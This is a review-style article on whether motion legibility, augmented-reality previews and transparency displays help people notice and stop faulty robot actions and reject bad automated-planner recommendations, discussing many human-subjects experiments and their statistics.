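Even with so few participants, the advantage over plan order is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0014). The advantage over reverse order is less certain (p = 0.04). Reading a plan backwards works fairly well because the last steps usually achieve the goal, so a developer could get part of the benefit by reversing the plan, without modeling the listener.

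For the medicine bottle, this method would probably start with "I will put the bottle in the bin", which is what the owner most needs to hear. But a step that reveals the goal isn't always the one that would do harm. Suppose the robot has to push the glass to the edge of the table to reach the bottle. Every plan for the bottle includes this step, whether it ends at the cabinet or the bin, so the method would leave it until last. An owner who stopped listening after two sentences wouldn't hear about the glass.

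### A clear goal can still be unwanted

Legible motion helps an observer tell which of several known goals the robot is pursuing, but it doesn't show whether the robot's beliefs are true. If the robot wrongly believes that a bottle is empty, it moves its hand toward the bin exactly as it would if the bottle were empty.

The model also works poorly for goals that the observer doesn't expect. In the example, the owner considered the bin as likely as the cabinet. An owner who has asked for the medicine to go in the cabinet might give the bin a probability of only 5 percent. By the same formula, this rises to 8 percent halfway along the straight path and 11 percent at (1, 1). The detour helps, but the owner still believes that the bottle is going to the cabinet. If the owner hasn't considered the bin as a possible goal, its probability stays at zero however the hand moves. Real people would presumably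 notice eventually that the hand was above the bin, but perhaps too late.

The experiments avoided this difficulty by having participants identify the robot's goal from a short list. Participants didn't have to say whether they would have stopped the robot, so their scores measure an early step toward catching a misaligned plan, but not correct rejection.

Robots could communicate more than goals through their movements. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes work on motion that lets people infer what a robot is trying to optimize or how uncertain it is. A hesitant movement toward the bin might prompt the owner to look at the bottle, but a robot that is confident and wrong wouldn't hesitate. Motion can also mislead, and Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legibility to deception.

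### Seeing the arm's path before it moves

An augmented-reality headset can draw the robot's whole path, including its endpoint, over the wearer's view of the room in advance, so the robot doesn't need to exaggerate its movements. The preview can also show that the arm is about to hit something, and researchers have tested whether people notice.

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether the arm of a Baxter robot would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways. With a HoloLens headset, they saw a trail of blue virtual arms among the real blocks and could walk around them. On a monitor, they saw the same trail with a depth camera's point cloud of the blocks, and changed the view with a mouse and keyboard. Without a preview, they watched the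 real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

Exactly half of the movements led to a collision, though participants didn't know this. The researchers arranged the blocks so that some hid others from any single viewpoint. These are the results in the journal version, *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019):

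| | Headset | Monitor | Watching the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Time per judgment | 12.0 s | 19.4 s | Not comparable |
| Felt able to predict collisions (out of 7) | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

People made significantly more accurate judgments with the headset than with the monitor or by watching the arm. They also took 38 percent less time per judgment with the headset than with the monitor. (The 2017 version reports 62 percent, but its average times work out to 38.) The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm, and people found it cumbersome.

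This is better evidence about finding faults than PerceptTwin's study of simulated plans, where an error message could reveal the answer. Here the display didn't mark collisions, and people had to recognize both safe and unsafe paths. Their sensitivity also rose, which shows that they got better at telling the two apart and weren't just more willing to report a collision.

Even so, people wearing the headset were wrong about a quarter of the time. Rosen and colleagues don't give separate error rates for colliding and safe paths, but if the two were equal, participants missed about one collision in four. The researchers consider false alarms a problem because they slow the work, but for an owner watching a robot handle medicine, a missed collision is probably much worse than a needless pause.

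The result for watching the arm is discouraging for anyone who relies only on a stop button, since guessing would have been right half the time. But everyone watched the arm first, without any practice, which may have lowered their scores. The comparison between headset and monitor is fairer because half the participants used each one first.

### What a headset preview can and cannot reveal

A robot's motion planner can check a path for collisions with everything on its map, so a person is most useful when the map is wrong. If the robot has missed the glass next to the medicine bottle, a simulation built from the map will omit the glass too, but someone wearing a headset will see the virtual arm pass through the real glass. Rosen and colleagues used prerecorded movements, so they didn't test this case directly, but it calls for the same judgment their participants made.

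The design of the preview affects which collisions people can see. Rosen and colleagues first tried an animation of the moving arm, but people had to watch it several times to inspect the whole path. A line showing only the hand's route would have been simpler but would have hidden a collision at the elbow. They settled on a trail of whole arms that changes from light to dark blue to show the direction of movement.

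Over a long session, the overlay drifted by several centimeters, about the width of a medicine bottle. The headset also had a narrow field of view and drew the virtual arm in front of real objects even when it should have been behind them. Newer headsets have probably reduced these problems, but a small alignment error can still make a collision look like a near miss.

The complete system also let the wearer reject a path and ask for another with the same start and end, but the experiment left this feature out. Because the planner works partly at random, the wearer would have to check the whole new path.

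Collisions are also unusually easy to spot, since participants knew exactly what to look for and could see everything they needed. A path that carries the medicine to the bin without touching anything would count as safe in this experiment. The preview would show where the path ended, so an owner who was thinking about the destination could object. The study didn't address whether people notice a wrong destination while they are checking for collisions.

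### Previews for drones and hidden robots

Some robots have few ways to show their intentions through movement. Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022) note in *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction* that a drone can't gesture or direct its gaze, and that its noise may drown out spoken signals. Any robot in a cluttered room may lack the space to take a more legible path.

In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) tested headset displays with people who worked near a flying drone. VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, an interview with Daniel Szafir, one of the researchers, covers three of the designs:

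- NavPoints drew the planned flight path as lines between spheres, with timers showing when the drone would reach and leave each point. Small moving spheres showed its future speed.
- Arrow sent a virtual arrow along the path a short time ahead of the drone and left a line behind it.
- Gaze covered the drone with a large virtual eye that looked toward its next destination.

Several of the headset designs helped people do their own tasks more efficiently than when they could see only which way the drone was facing. NavPoints worked best, and people liked it most. Arrow gave less detail, and the giant eye made at least one participant nervous.

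NavPoints also showed a lot of information, which the team had worried might distract people, but the trouble came from another design that they dropped after early trials. That design surrounded the drone's future path with virtual walls to show people where not to walk, but the walls kept appearing and disappearing and cluttered the view. A third design, also rejected, drew the path on the floor, which didn't show the drone's height. In these trials, how the information fitted into the room seems to have mattered more than the amount.

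The experiment measured how well people worked around a drone. Knowing where the drone will be in ten seconds helps a person stay out of its way, even if it is on the wrong errand. *Seeing Thru Walls* (Gu et al., 2021) studied a similar situation, with 18 people fetching objects near a T-junction while a mobile robot moved around out of sight. A headset showed them the robot through the wall, with an arrow for its planned direction. People felt safer, worked more efficiently and were more comfortable with the robot in their personal space. That comfort is useful when the arrow is right, but a wrong arrow may lead the same person to step into the robot's path.

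More recent work also lets people direct the robot. In *Intuitive Human-Drone Collaborative Navigation in Unknown Environments through Mixed Reality* (2025), users set goals or routes for a drone in a headset while its software handled navigation and replanning. They reported lower mental workload and explored more of an unknown indoor space in a fixed time than when they steered by the drone's camera view. The headset was only part of the change, because the drone also did more of the flying itself. Not having to steer leaves people more attention for checking the route, but the study didn't measure whether they used it to catch bad routes.

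## Displays of what a nearby robot sees and is doing

A headset preview can show the owner that the arm will end up above the bin, but not whether the robot misheard the instruction or mislabeled the bottle. A screen next to the robot can reveal both errors while the robot works. Researchers have tested several such displays with people who stood near a robot or watched one on video. Most of these studies measured how well people understood the robot, or how well they thought they did. In *Mirror Eyes*, a 2025 experiment, people also had to stop a robot that was about to make a mistake.

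### Seeing what the robot has heard

In *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency*, Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak (2016) had 20 people give spoken commands to a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. One command was to pick up a pill bottle, and the next was to put it on the bottom shelf of a bookcase. The robot had to work out what each command meant but did not have to carry it out.

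Its software kept a scene graph and chose the action and target that maximized

P(action | context) × P(target | scene, action) × P(gesture | target, scene) × P(speech | action, target, scene)

The context is whether the robot's hand is empty. If someone says "pick up the cup" and there is a red cup and a green one, the speech fits both equally well. But if the person is pointing slightly closer to the red cup, the gesture term favors it.

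The robot always repeated the command, looked and pointed at the target, and asked the person to confirm. In two of the three sessions, people also had a display, on a screen in one session and in a virtual-reality headset in the other. It showed a 3D picture of the room with each detected object colored and numbered, a cursor for where the person was pointing, the last sentence the software had recognized, and the command it had inferred. The display let people tell which step had gone wrong. One participant found out that the software had recognized "dust" as "does" and so found no action word.

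With the screen, people's commands were significantly more accurate and took less time. Pointing contributed to about 10 percent of commands without a display, 30 percent with the screen and 50 percent with the headset. With the screen, twelve people used the robot's own object numbers at least once, as in "pick up object 72".

Perlmutter and colleagues counted a command as accurate if the person confirmed the right action and target. Approving a misunderstanding would therefore have lowered the score, so the score partly reflects whether people caught faults. But better pointing and clearer wording also gave the robot fewer chances to misunderstand, and the score doesn't separate this effect from people catching faults. Practice may also have raised the scores, because the session without a display always came first. The statistical analysis allowed for practice by assuming that people improved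 at the same rate between all sessions, but people often learn fastest at the beginning.

The gains disappeared when the researchers removed the display for the last five commands of a session. People seem to have relied on it in the moment without learning much they could apply later. That is no problem for a supervisor who keeps watching the display. However, the researchers had told the robot which objects were in the room and where, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed a pill bottle with the wrong label.

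Participants rated their understanding of the robot very highly in all three sessions. But their comments show that some had been wrong at first. One had suspected that a person was controlling the robot and changed their mind only after seeing the display.

### Showing what the robot is trying to do

Participants in that study received instructions about the parts of the display. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested a display without explaining it to participants. A small robot on tracks moved around a pen, searching for people. Its program had six priorities, called drives, such as "Detect Human", "Emergency Avoid" and "Sleep". The display showed a diagram of these drives and highlighted the active ones.

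Forty-five people watched a video of the robot, and 55 visitors to a science center watched the robot itself. About half of each group also saw the display. They then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, for example why its lights flashed. A researcher who didn't know which group each person was in scored the answers from 0 to 6.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
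| Accuracy, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy, in person | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, in person | 50% | 89% |

Accuracy nearly doubled in both experiments, and both increases were statistically significant. Some of this gain may have come just from reading the labels, since "Detect Human" describes much of what the robot is for. Even with the display, many people misunderstood the robot, including some with degrees in science or engineering. One thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket.

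Eighty-nine percent of the people who saw the robot and its display in person said they understood its objective, yet their answers earned only 59 percent of the available points on average. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a display can make people feel better informed than they are. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham reports that average accuracy did not exceed 59 percent in any of his experiments. He also found that people watching a video of a robot were much more confident that they understood it when the robot described its activity aloud.

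The robot in these experiments worked as intended, so viewers had no fault to find.

### Explaining three failed lessons

Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, used a robot that did run into trouble. In an online study, 122 people watched videos of someone teaching a robot the word "cup". In a successful lesson, the teacher tells the robot to learn an object, shows its lower camera a printed marker on the cup, and then says "This is a cup." Everyone watched a successful lesson first. They then saw three failed ones in random order:

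- The teacher turned the marker sideways, so the robot couldn't detect it.
- The teacher said "It is a cup", but the software accepted only exact phrases.
- The teacher named the cup before showing it, but the program required the opposite order.

Each time, the robot announced that something had gone wrong and ended the lesson. Participants had to explain why.

The researchers compared four groups. A baseline group of 24 people had no extra help. Another 38 first watched an instruction video about the robot's parts and their limits, such as the robot's ability to recognize only the markers. A third group of 29 saw a live display next to each lesson instead, and the remaining 31 had both the video and the display.

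The display showed the robot's camera images, with a green box around the marker the robot was attending to and red boxes around any others. A chat window showed each sentence the software had recognized, in a green bubble if it could interpret the sentence and a red one if it couldn't. An icon showed whether the robot was speaking, listening, scanning, storing information or busy.

The table gives p-values for comparing the number of correct explanations in each group with the number in the baseline group. Values below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

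| Help | Marker turned | Wrong phrase | Wrong order | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction video | 0.016 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Live display | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |

Only the video and display together helped people with all three failures. Across the three, people given both also did significantly better than those given just the video or just the display. The video alone helped people explain the turned marker, probably because they had learned from it that the robot needed to see a marker.

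People who had only the display didn't differ significantly from the baseline group in explaining any of the three failures, or all three together. Hindemith and colleagues write that the display alone made people worse at this, and blame too much information, but their tests don't support the claim that it did harm. With groups of 29 and 24 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, so the display alone may have helped a little, hurt a little or done nothing.

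Overload is also only a guess, since the researchers didn't measure mental workload. The group with both kinds of help saw the same screen during the failed lessons and did best, so the amount of information can't fully explain the problem. (Overload is a more obvious danger when one person watches many robots.) A simpler explanation is that people who hadn't seen the video didn't know what the colors and icons meant, or which rules the robot followed. A red bubble around "It is a cup" shows that the software couldn't interpret the sentence, but not that "This is a cup" would have worked. Hindemith and colleagues also mention this confusion. If confusion is the main cause, removing half the display wouldn't help, but a short explanation might.

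Among participants who gave correct explanations, more than half said they had noticed the turned marker in the failed lesson itself. To spot the wrong phrase and the wrong order, people relied more on comparing the failed lesson with the successful one. A supervisor may therefore need to see the robot do a task properly before they can tell from a display what has gone wrong.

### How much instruction is enough

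In contrast to this result, the unexplained display in Wortham and colleagues' study helped, perhaps because its labels were in plain words and people had to describe the robot's general purpose rather than find the cause of a particular failure. People probably need less instruction when a display names what they have to find out.

A display may not help even when people have been taught how the robot works. In a follow-up study, *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) showed 81 people a video of more than eight minutes about how a simulated robot made decisions, then gave them 30 minutes to teach it the names of three areas in an apartment. All the participants had a diagram of the robot's sensors and behaviors. For some, the diagram also showed live sensor values and highlighted the behavior that was running.

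The live version didn't measurably improve people's answers to questions about how the robot worked. Seventeen of 21 people with the live version completed the task, compared with 13 of 20 with only the fixed diagram, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. The other two groups also had to program part of the robot's behavior. They learned more about its structure, but only 12 of 20 in each group completed the task, partly because many spent too long on the programming or never finished it.

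Across all the groups, people who completed the task knew more about how the robot worked. This fits the idea that knowledge helps, but they may also have learned more by completing it, or the same people may have been good at both the task and understanding the robot.

Even people with technical training can have trouble reading an explicit record. In *KG-Retailbot*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 students and researchers with backgrounds in robotics or electronics information about a simulated shop robot. Some could browse a graph of products and their properties, including mass and position, while others could also ask a chatbot about them. Participants with only the graph averaged 0.31 on a weighted recall score from 0 to 1, while those who also had the chatbot averaged 0.65.

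Each of these groups had only seven people, and the chatbot group had 15 minutes instead of 10, so the extra time may explain part of the difference. The test also required people to remember exact coordinates, which a supervisor could look up. Still, the low score suggests that people can open the graph and read every entry without taking in the relevant ones.

### Understanding a robot and feeling that one does

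A supervisor who wrongly thinks they understand a display is probably a greater danger than one who knows they don't, because the second can ask for help. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) measured both actual and perceived understanding over five weeks in a rehabilitation unit. A robot patrolled the patients' rooms and alerted staff by phone if it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open.

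Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants filled in 105 questionnaires at different times. They answered six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after a closed-door alarm, and rated how sure they were of each answer. The researchers converted the answers and the ratings to scales from 0 to 1. These are the averages for 19 people before and after a hands-on tutorial:

| | Before | After |
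|---|---|---|
| Features the tutorial explained: actual understanding | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Features the tutorial explained: felt understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Other features: actual understanding | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Other features: felt understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial worked for what it covered, but people also felt much surer about things it hadn't covered, where their answers didn't improve significantly. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored about 0.20. Confidence and accuracy aren't directly comparable, since a confidence of 0.41 doesn't mean that someone expects to be right 41 percent of the time, so the changes in each are more informative than the levels.

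The mismatch was worse when people had used the robot more. The more hours they had spent logged in to the robot's app, the surer they felt about features they had had no way to learn about (r = 0.30) and the less often they were right about them (r = −0.40). Hours logged in are only a rough measure of use. Some people also filled in more than one of the 67 questionnaires, so the correlations are weaker evidence than if 67 different people had answered.

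Gebellí and colleagues think the robot worked in ways people didn't expect, and that nothing corrected people's wrong guesses about it. For example, the robot assumed a door was closed if it couldn't find a way into the room. A nurse who thought it looked for a door handle might not expect a false alarm when a cart blocked an open doorway. The app had a button that gave further explanations of some alerts, but people have little reason to press it if they already feel sure of their guesses.

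This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026), 30 people asked a robot to fetch things from another room. In one condition, a second robot in the same room as the person reported progress and asked before the first one retried a failed step. In the other, people got no updates unless the whole task failed. They rated the version with updates as clearer and more dependable, and 83 percent preferred it. They spent 85 percent of the time facing something relevant to the task with updates and 16 percent without, which isn't surprising, because without updates there was little to follow. The researchers didn't measure whether people noticed errors.

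### Stopping a robot before it makes the mistake

In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), by Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute, people did have to catch errors. The robot has two arms and a movable head with a screen that shows a pair of eyes. The eyes turn toward whatever the robot is attending to. In the mirror version, each pupil shows a small camera image of that object, like a reflection. For example, when the robot has picked up a bottle and is about to put it on a plate, people can see the plate in its eyes before the arm starts moving there.

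Each of the 33 participants told the robot to put an object on a plate, watched it work, and said "stop" if it was making a mistake. Participants did this three times with the mirror images and three times without, in random order. In each set of three, the robot did one task correctly, picked up the wrong object in another, and chose the wrong plate in the third. The researchers caused these mistakes by setting up the robot's language model to misinterpret certain names. They told participants nothing about the eyes.

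| | Ordinary eyes | Mirror eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to stop, wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s |
| Average time to stop, wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s |
| Felt awareness of what the robot was processing | 3.42 | 4.90 |
| Overall user experience (−3 to 3) | 0.48 | 1.84 |

People stopped the robot about a second earlier on average with the mirror images, a statistically significant difference, but the results varied widely between people. When the robot was going to use the wrong plate, a few participants stopped it about 10 seconds earlier than anyone did with ordinary eyes. Four such people would be enough to account for the whole average gain on that error. According to Krüger and colleagues, most of the others also seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate, but waited until its arm moved to stop it.

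Their hesitation made sense. A robot might look at a plate because it will use the plate next or because it is scanning the table, and nobody had told participants which. Krüger and colleagues expect people to stop the robot sooner as they gain experience. A sentence of instruction might have the same effect, but it could also lead people to interrupt harmless glances. The researchers deliberately left it out to test whether the eyes were intuitive.

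The study reports when people said "stop", but not how many errors they missed or how often they stopped a correct action. The analysis appears to include 128 of a possible 132 stop times, and the paper doesn't explain the missing four. So most people probably stopped most errors with either kind of eyes, and the mirror images mainly affected the timing. Without the number of needless stops, it's unclear whether people recognized errors sooner or were just more willing to interrupt. Two of every three tasks contained an error, far more than a supervisor would normally see.

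These participants didn't need to know why the robot was wrong. Someone who has asked for the white plate can object as soon as the robot turns to the red one, without knowing that the software has confused the two. The people who watched the failed cup lessons had to find the cause of a failure the robot had already announced, and they didn't have to intervene. A display could therefore be good for diagnosing errors but poor for stopping them, or the reverse. A log of recognized sentences can help an engineer work out afterwards why the medicine went into the bin. To save the medicine, the owner needs to remember what they asked for, be looking at the robot, and know that a reflection of the bin means the bottle is going there next. The display gains them no time if they wait to see the arm move toward the bin before acting.

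## Checking an automated planner's proposals for uncrewed vehicles

An operator of drones or driverless ground vehicles often has to judge a plan before any vehicle moves. A planner proposes which vehicle to use, and the operator accepts the proposal or chooses another. Researchers have simulated this decision many times, and these experiments have counted correct rejections more often than any other group of experiments on transparency displays. In most of the recent experiments, more transparency helped people accept good plans but did not help them reject bad ones.

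### One mission

Much of the recent work comes from the University of Western Australia, whose researchers designed their displays in consultation with Australian defence scientists. In each simulated mission, a map shows an area to search and two vehicles that could go there by land, air or water. Each vehicle has separate scores for the time it needs, the fuel it would use and how easily others could discover it. Lower scores are better, and percentages show how much each score matters for the mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as storms or traffic, which raise or lower a score if they lie on the vehicle's route.

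This is an invented mission that follows those rules:

| | Weight | Ground vehicle | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 20% | 30 | 22 |
| Discoverability | 40% | 12 | 15 |
| Fuel | 40% | 20, plus 6 for traffic on its route | 25 |

Without traffic, the ground vehicle would be better on discoverability and fuel, which carry 80 percent of the weight. But the traffic raises the ground vehicle's fuel score to 26, which makes the aircraft better on fuel and time. Those carry 60 percent of the weight, so the operator should send the aircraft.

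An automated planner, the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. Suppose it leaves the traffic out of its calculations and proposes the ground vehicle. The most transparent display has a bar for each score the Recommender calculated, with a symbol above the bar for each condition it included. The ground vehicle's fuel bar would show 20 with no traffic symbol. A participant who compares the bar with the map can see that the traffic is missing and choose Plan B. With a less transparent display, participants have to work out the effect of the traffic themselves.

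The Recommender makes scripted errors, in which it either misses a condition or miscalculates its effect. Some errors are too small to change which vehicle is better, so people have to judge whether a mistake matters instead of rejecting every plan that contains one. After each mission, they learn whether the proposal was right.

### Early results with reasons and uncertainty

The best-known early experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), used a different simulator. Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicles on missions, and a planner recommended one of two plans. The simplest display showed only the basic plans. The next added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or how well it suited the mission. The fullest also showed uncertainty, for example that fog might affect speed in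 ways the planner couldn't predict.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, reports how often people accepted the planner's advice when it was right:

| Display | Correct acceptances |
|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% |

Showing the planner's reasons accounted for most of the improvement, and the last two rates did not differ significantly. Response time and workload did not change noticeably. Participants also got better at correctly rejecting proposals, according to van de Merwe and colleagues. Their trust in the planner rose only when the display included uncertainty.

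Other early results were less encouraging. In a similar 2016 experiment by Stowers and colleagues, people accepted correct plans most often with the fullest display, but found the system less usable when it listed uncertainties. Bhaskara also describes experiments by Wright and colleagues in which extra information made performance worse. In one, a planner recommended new routes for a convoy and gave a reason, such as dense fog. The fullest version also showed how old the fog report was. This seems to have made the advice more ambiguous, perhaps because people weren't sure what an hour-old report implied about the route.

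### More good plans accepted, no more bad plans refused

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether transparency works equally well with more and less reliable planners (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 2023). They had 193 people each judge 120 missions. About half saw only the Recommender's final scores (medium transparency), and the others also saw how it had calculated them (high transparency). Within each group, the Recommender's information was accurate 90 percent of the time for some people and 65 percent of the time for others.

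| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 88% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Correct rejections, 90% reliable Recommender | 67% | 65% |

The fuller display made people faster and reduced their workload, but it had no significant effect on correct rejections. It helped most with accepting good advice from the less reliable Recommender, which people with the medium display often failed to do. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because an acceptance counted as correct only if the participant also correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who chose the right vehicle but missed a harmless miscalculation got no credit.

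With high transparency, people rejected 76 percent of wrong plans from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 percent from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the more reliable Recommender less carefully, as theories of attention predict. But the evidence for this difference is modest. The reported p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a one-sided test, and the broader analysis found no significant effect of reliability on rejections. The more reliable Recommender also gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, so each person saw at most 12 wrong plans from it.

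Even if people really do reject a smaller share of a more reliable planner's wrong plans, that planner can still be safer because it produces fewer of them. Suppose one planner is wrong in 30 missions out of 100 and people miss 24 percent of its wrong plans, so about seven get through. If another is wrong in 10 missions out of 100 and people miss 35 percent, only three or four get through. Ideally, a transparency display would have kept the rejection rate from falling, but in this experiment it did not.

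The same pattern is clearer in an experiment where everyone used both displays. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students judge 200 missions with a Recommender that was wrong a quarter of the time. Half the missions used a simple display that showed how much each score mattered, and half used the detailed bars and symbols.

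| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Signal detection theory helps explain why only one kind of decision improved. With the detailed display, people became better at telling right plans from wrong ones, but also more inclined to agree with the Recommender. Both changes increased correct acceptances of right plans, but their effects on correct rejections of wrong plans roughly cancelled out. The usual formulas suggest that if people's inclination to agree had stayed the same, their improved ability to tell the plans apart would have raised correct rejections by about five percentage points.

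Before working with the Recommender, the same people chose the right vehicle in about 83 percent of 20 practice missions. When the Recommender gave wrong advice, they chose the right vehicle less than three-quarters of the time. The practice missions may have been easier, but the gap suggests that some people accepted bad advice in missions they could have solved alone.

### Telling people how confident the planner is

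If a planner can tell when its advice is doubtful, it might help people decide when to check. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. For 67 of the participants, the Recommender stated in each mission whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers had explained that these labels meant 60 and 90 percent, and they were accurate:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
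|---|---|---|
| Plans that were right | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Correct acceptances | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 74% | 64% |

People were slower and more willing to reject a plan when the Recommender's label showed lower confidence, and quicker to agree when it showed higher confidence. But the labels did not make them more accurate overall. In 100 missions, they caught about 18 of the 25 wrong plans, the same number as people who saw no confidence labels.

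The detailed display didn't change this. The confidence label mainly affected how willing people were to agree. The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the bars more closely, and so catch more errors without rejecting more good plans.

The wrong plans labeled "highly confident" are the most worrying, because people let more than a third of them through. Each person saw only five such plans per block of 100 missions, so the exact rate is uncertain. A robot that wrongly believes the medicine bottle is empty might also be highly confident, and displaying that confidence would make the owner more likely to approve throwing the bottle away.

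Confidence information can still be useful. An organization that can send only some plans for a second check could start with those that have the lowest confidence. In this experiment, the half with the lowest confidence contained 80 percent of the wrong plans. But the organization would have to make sure someone did the second check, rather than just add a label and hope that the operator looks harder.

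### Leaving out the recommendation

The recommendation may discourage people from checking. In most of these experiments, people see the reasons and the recommended answer together, so they can look at the answer first and skip the reasons. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by having each of 142 participants judge 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. Some participants saw no calculations, others saw final scores, and the rest saw both the scores and how the system had calculated them.

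People chose the right vehicle 89 percent of the time with a recommendation and 85 percent without, and they decided slightly faster with one. This favors giving recommendations, but the 89 percent figure combines accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice. The recommendation was right in 82.5 percent of missions, so someone who always accepted it would have done nearly as well as people choosing unaided.

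Without a recommendation, people were better at judging whether the displayed calculations were accurate (94 against 93 percent, p = 0.04). This fits the idea that they examined the calculations more closely when they had to choose for themselves, but the difference is small.

The extra information improved people's choices only when it came with a recommendation. But the difference between its effects with and without one wasn't significant (p = 0.28), so this isn't strong evidence that people need a recommendation to benefit from the information. A sensible compromise might be to have people choose before seeing the recommendation, though this would take more time and the experiment didn't test it.

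### Letting people choose how much to see

Another option is to let people open the detailed display when they want it, which might make them pay more attention to it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The Recommender was wrong in a fifth of the missions. Participants used the simple display in some missions and the detailed one in others, and in a third set they could choose.

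When given the choice, participants used the detailed display in only 41 percent of missions on average, even though it was free and appeared immediately. Of the 161 participants, 33 never chose it and 16 always did. People in the first experiment chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often for missions labeled high-risk, where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40 percent, against 37 percent for low-risk missions).

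Having the choice didn't make people more accurate than always seeing the detailed display, and it didn't improve correct rejections in either experiment. In the first experiment, people accepted 92 percent of correct plans with the detailed display and 88 percent with the simple one, but the detailed display also made them more biased toward agreeing. They rejected a somewhat smaller share of wrong plans with it, though the difference wasn't significant.

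The way people used the choice is a problem for supervision because a mission can look easy to someone who has overlooked the condition that makes the plan wrong. In the invented mission above, someone who hasn't noticed the traffic has little reason to open the details. A safer design would open them automatically for actions that are hard to undo, such as throwing away medicine, and let the person choose for the rest. The person might still not check the details that open automatically.

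### How common each result is

People responded to an automated system's proposals in six of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. These include the three in which transparency improved both kinds of decision, and one in which it affected neither. In one of the six, airline pilots did less to verify the system's proposed landing sites when the display was more transparent.

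The review covers research up to January 2021, before most of the experiments described here. It also seems to count a 2021 experiment with the Recommender by Bhaskara's team among its three favorable results. But Tatasciore and colleagues, who include Shayne Loft, a member of that team, say that more transparency in that experiment led to fewer correct rejections, more bias toward agreeing and poorer sensitivity. Both descriptions could be right if the result depended on which displays were compared, but the disagreement shows that counting studies for and against transparency can be misleading.

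A better guide is an analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues that combines six experiments from the Western Australian group, including their own two. On average, high transparency increased correct acceptances and sensitivity. It also made people faster, reduced their workload, and led them to trust the system more and find it more usable. But it did not significantly improve correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender. The analysis gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and included the two in which transparency had shown little benefit. Its main limitation is that all six experiments used nearly the same task and came from the same group.

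Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, along with earlier reviews, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort. But "accurate use" includes both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so this evidence doesn't show that people catch more faults.

For this kind of task, there is strong evidence that transparency helps people accept good plans. The evidence that it helps them reject bad plans is mixed and comes mostly from the earlier experiments. It seems fairly common for transparency to make people more inclined to agree with the planner, but uncommon for it to clearly reduce correct rejections.

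### Showing the conditions instead of the reasoning

A display can also show the facts a suggestion depends on, so people can form their own view. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe along a proposed path. Everyone saw six charts of the path, covering values such as heat and speed. They made a decision, saw whether a simulated AI agreed, and could then change their minds.

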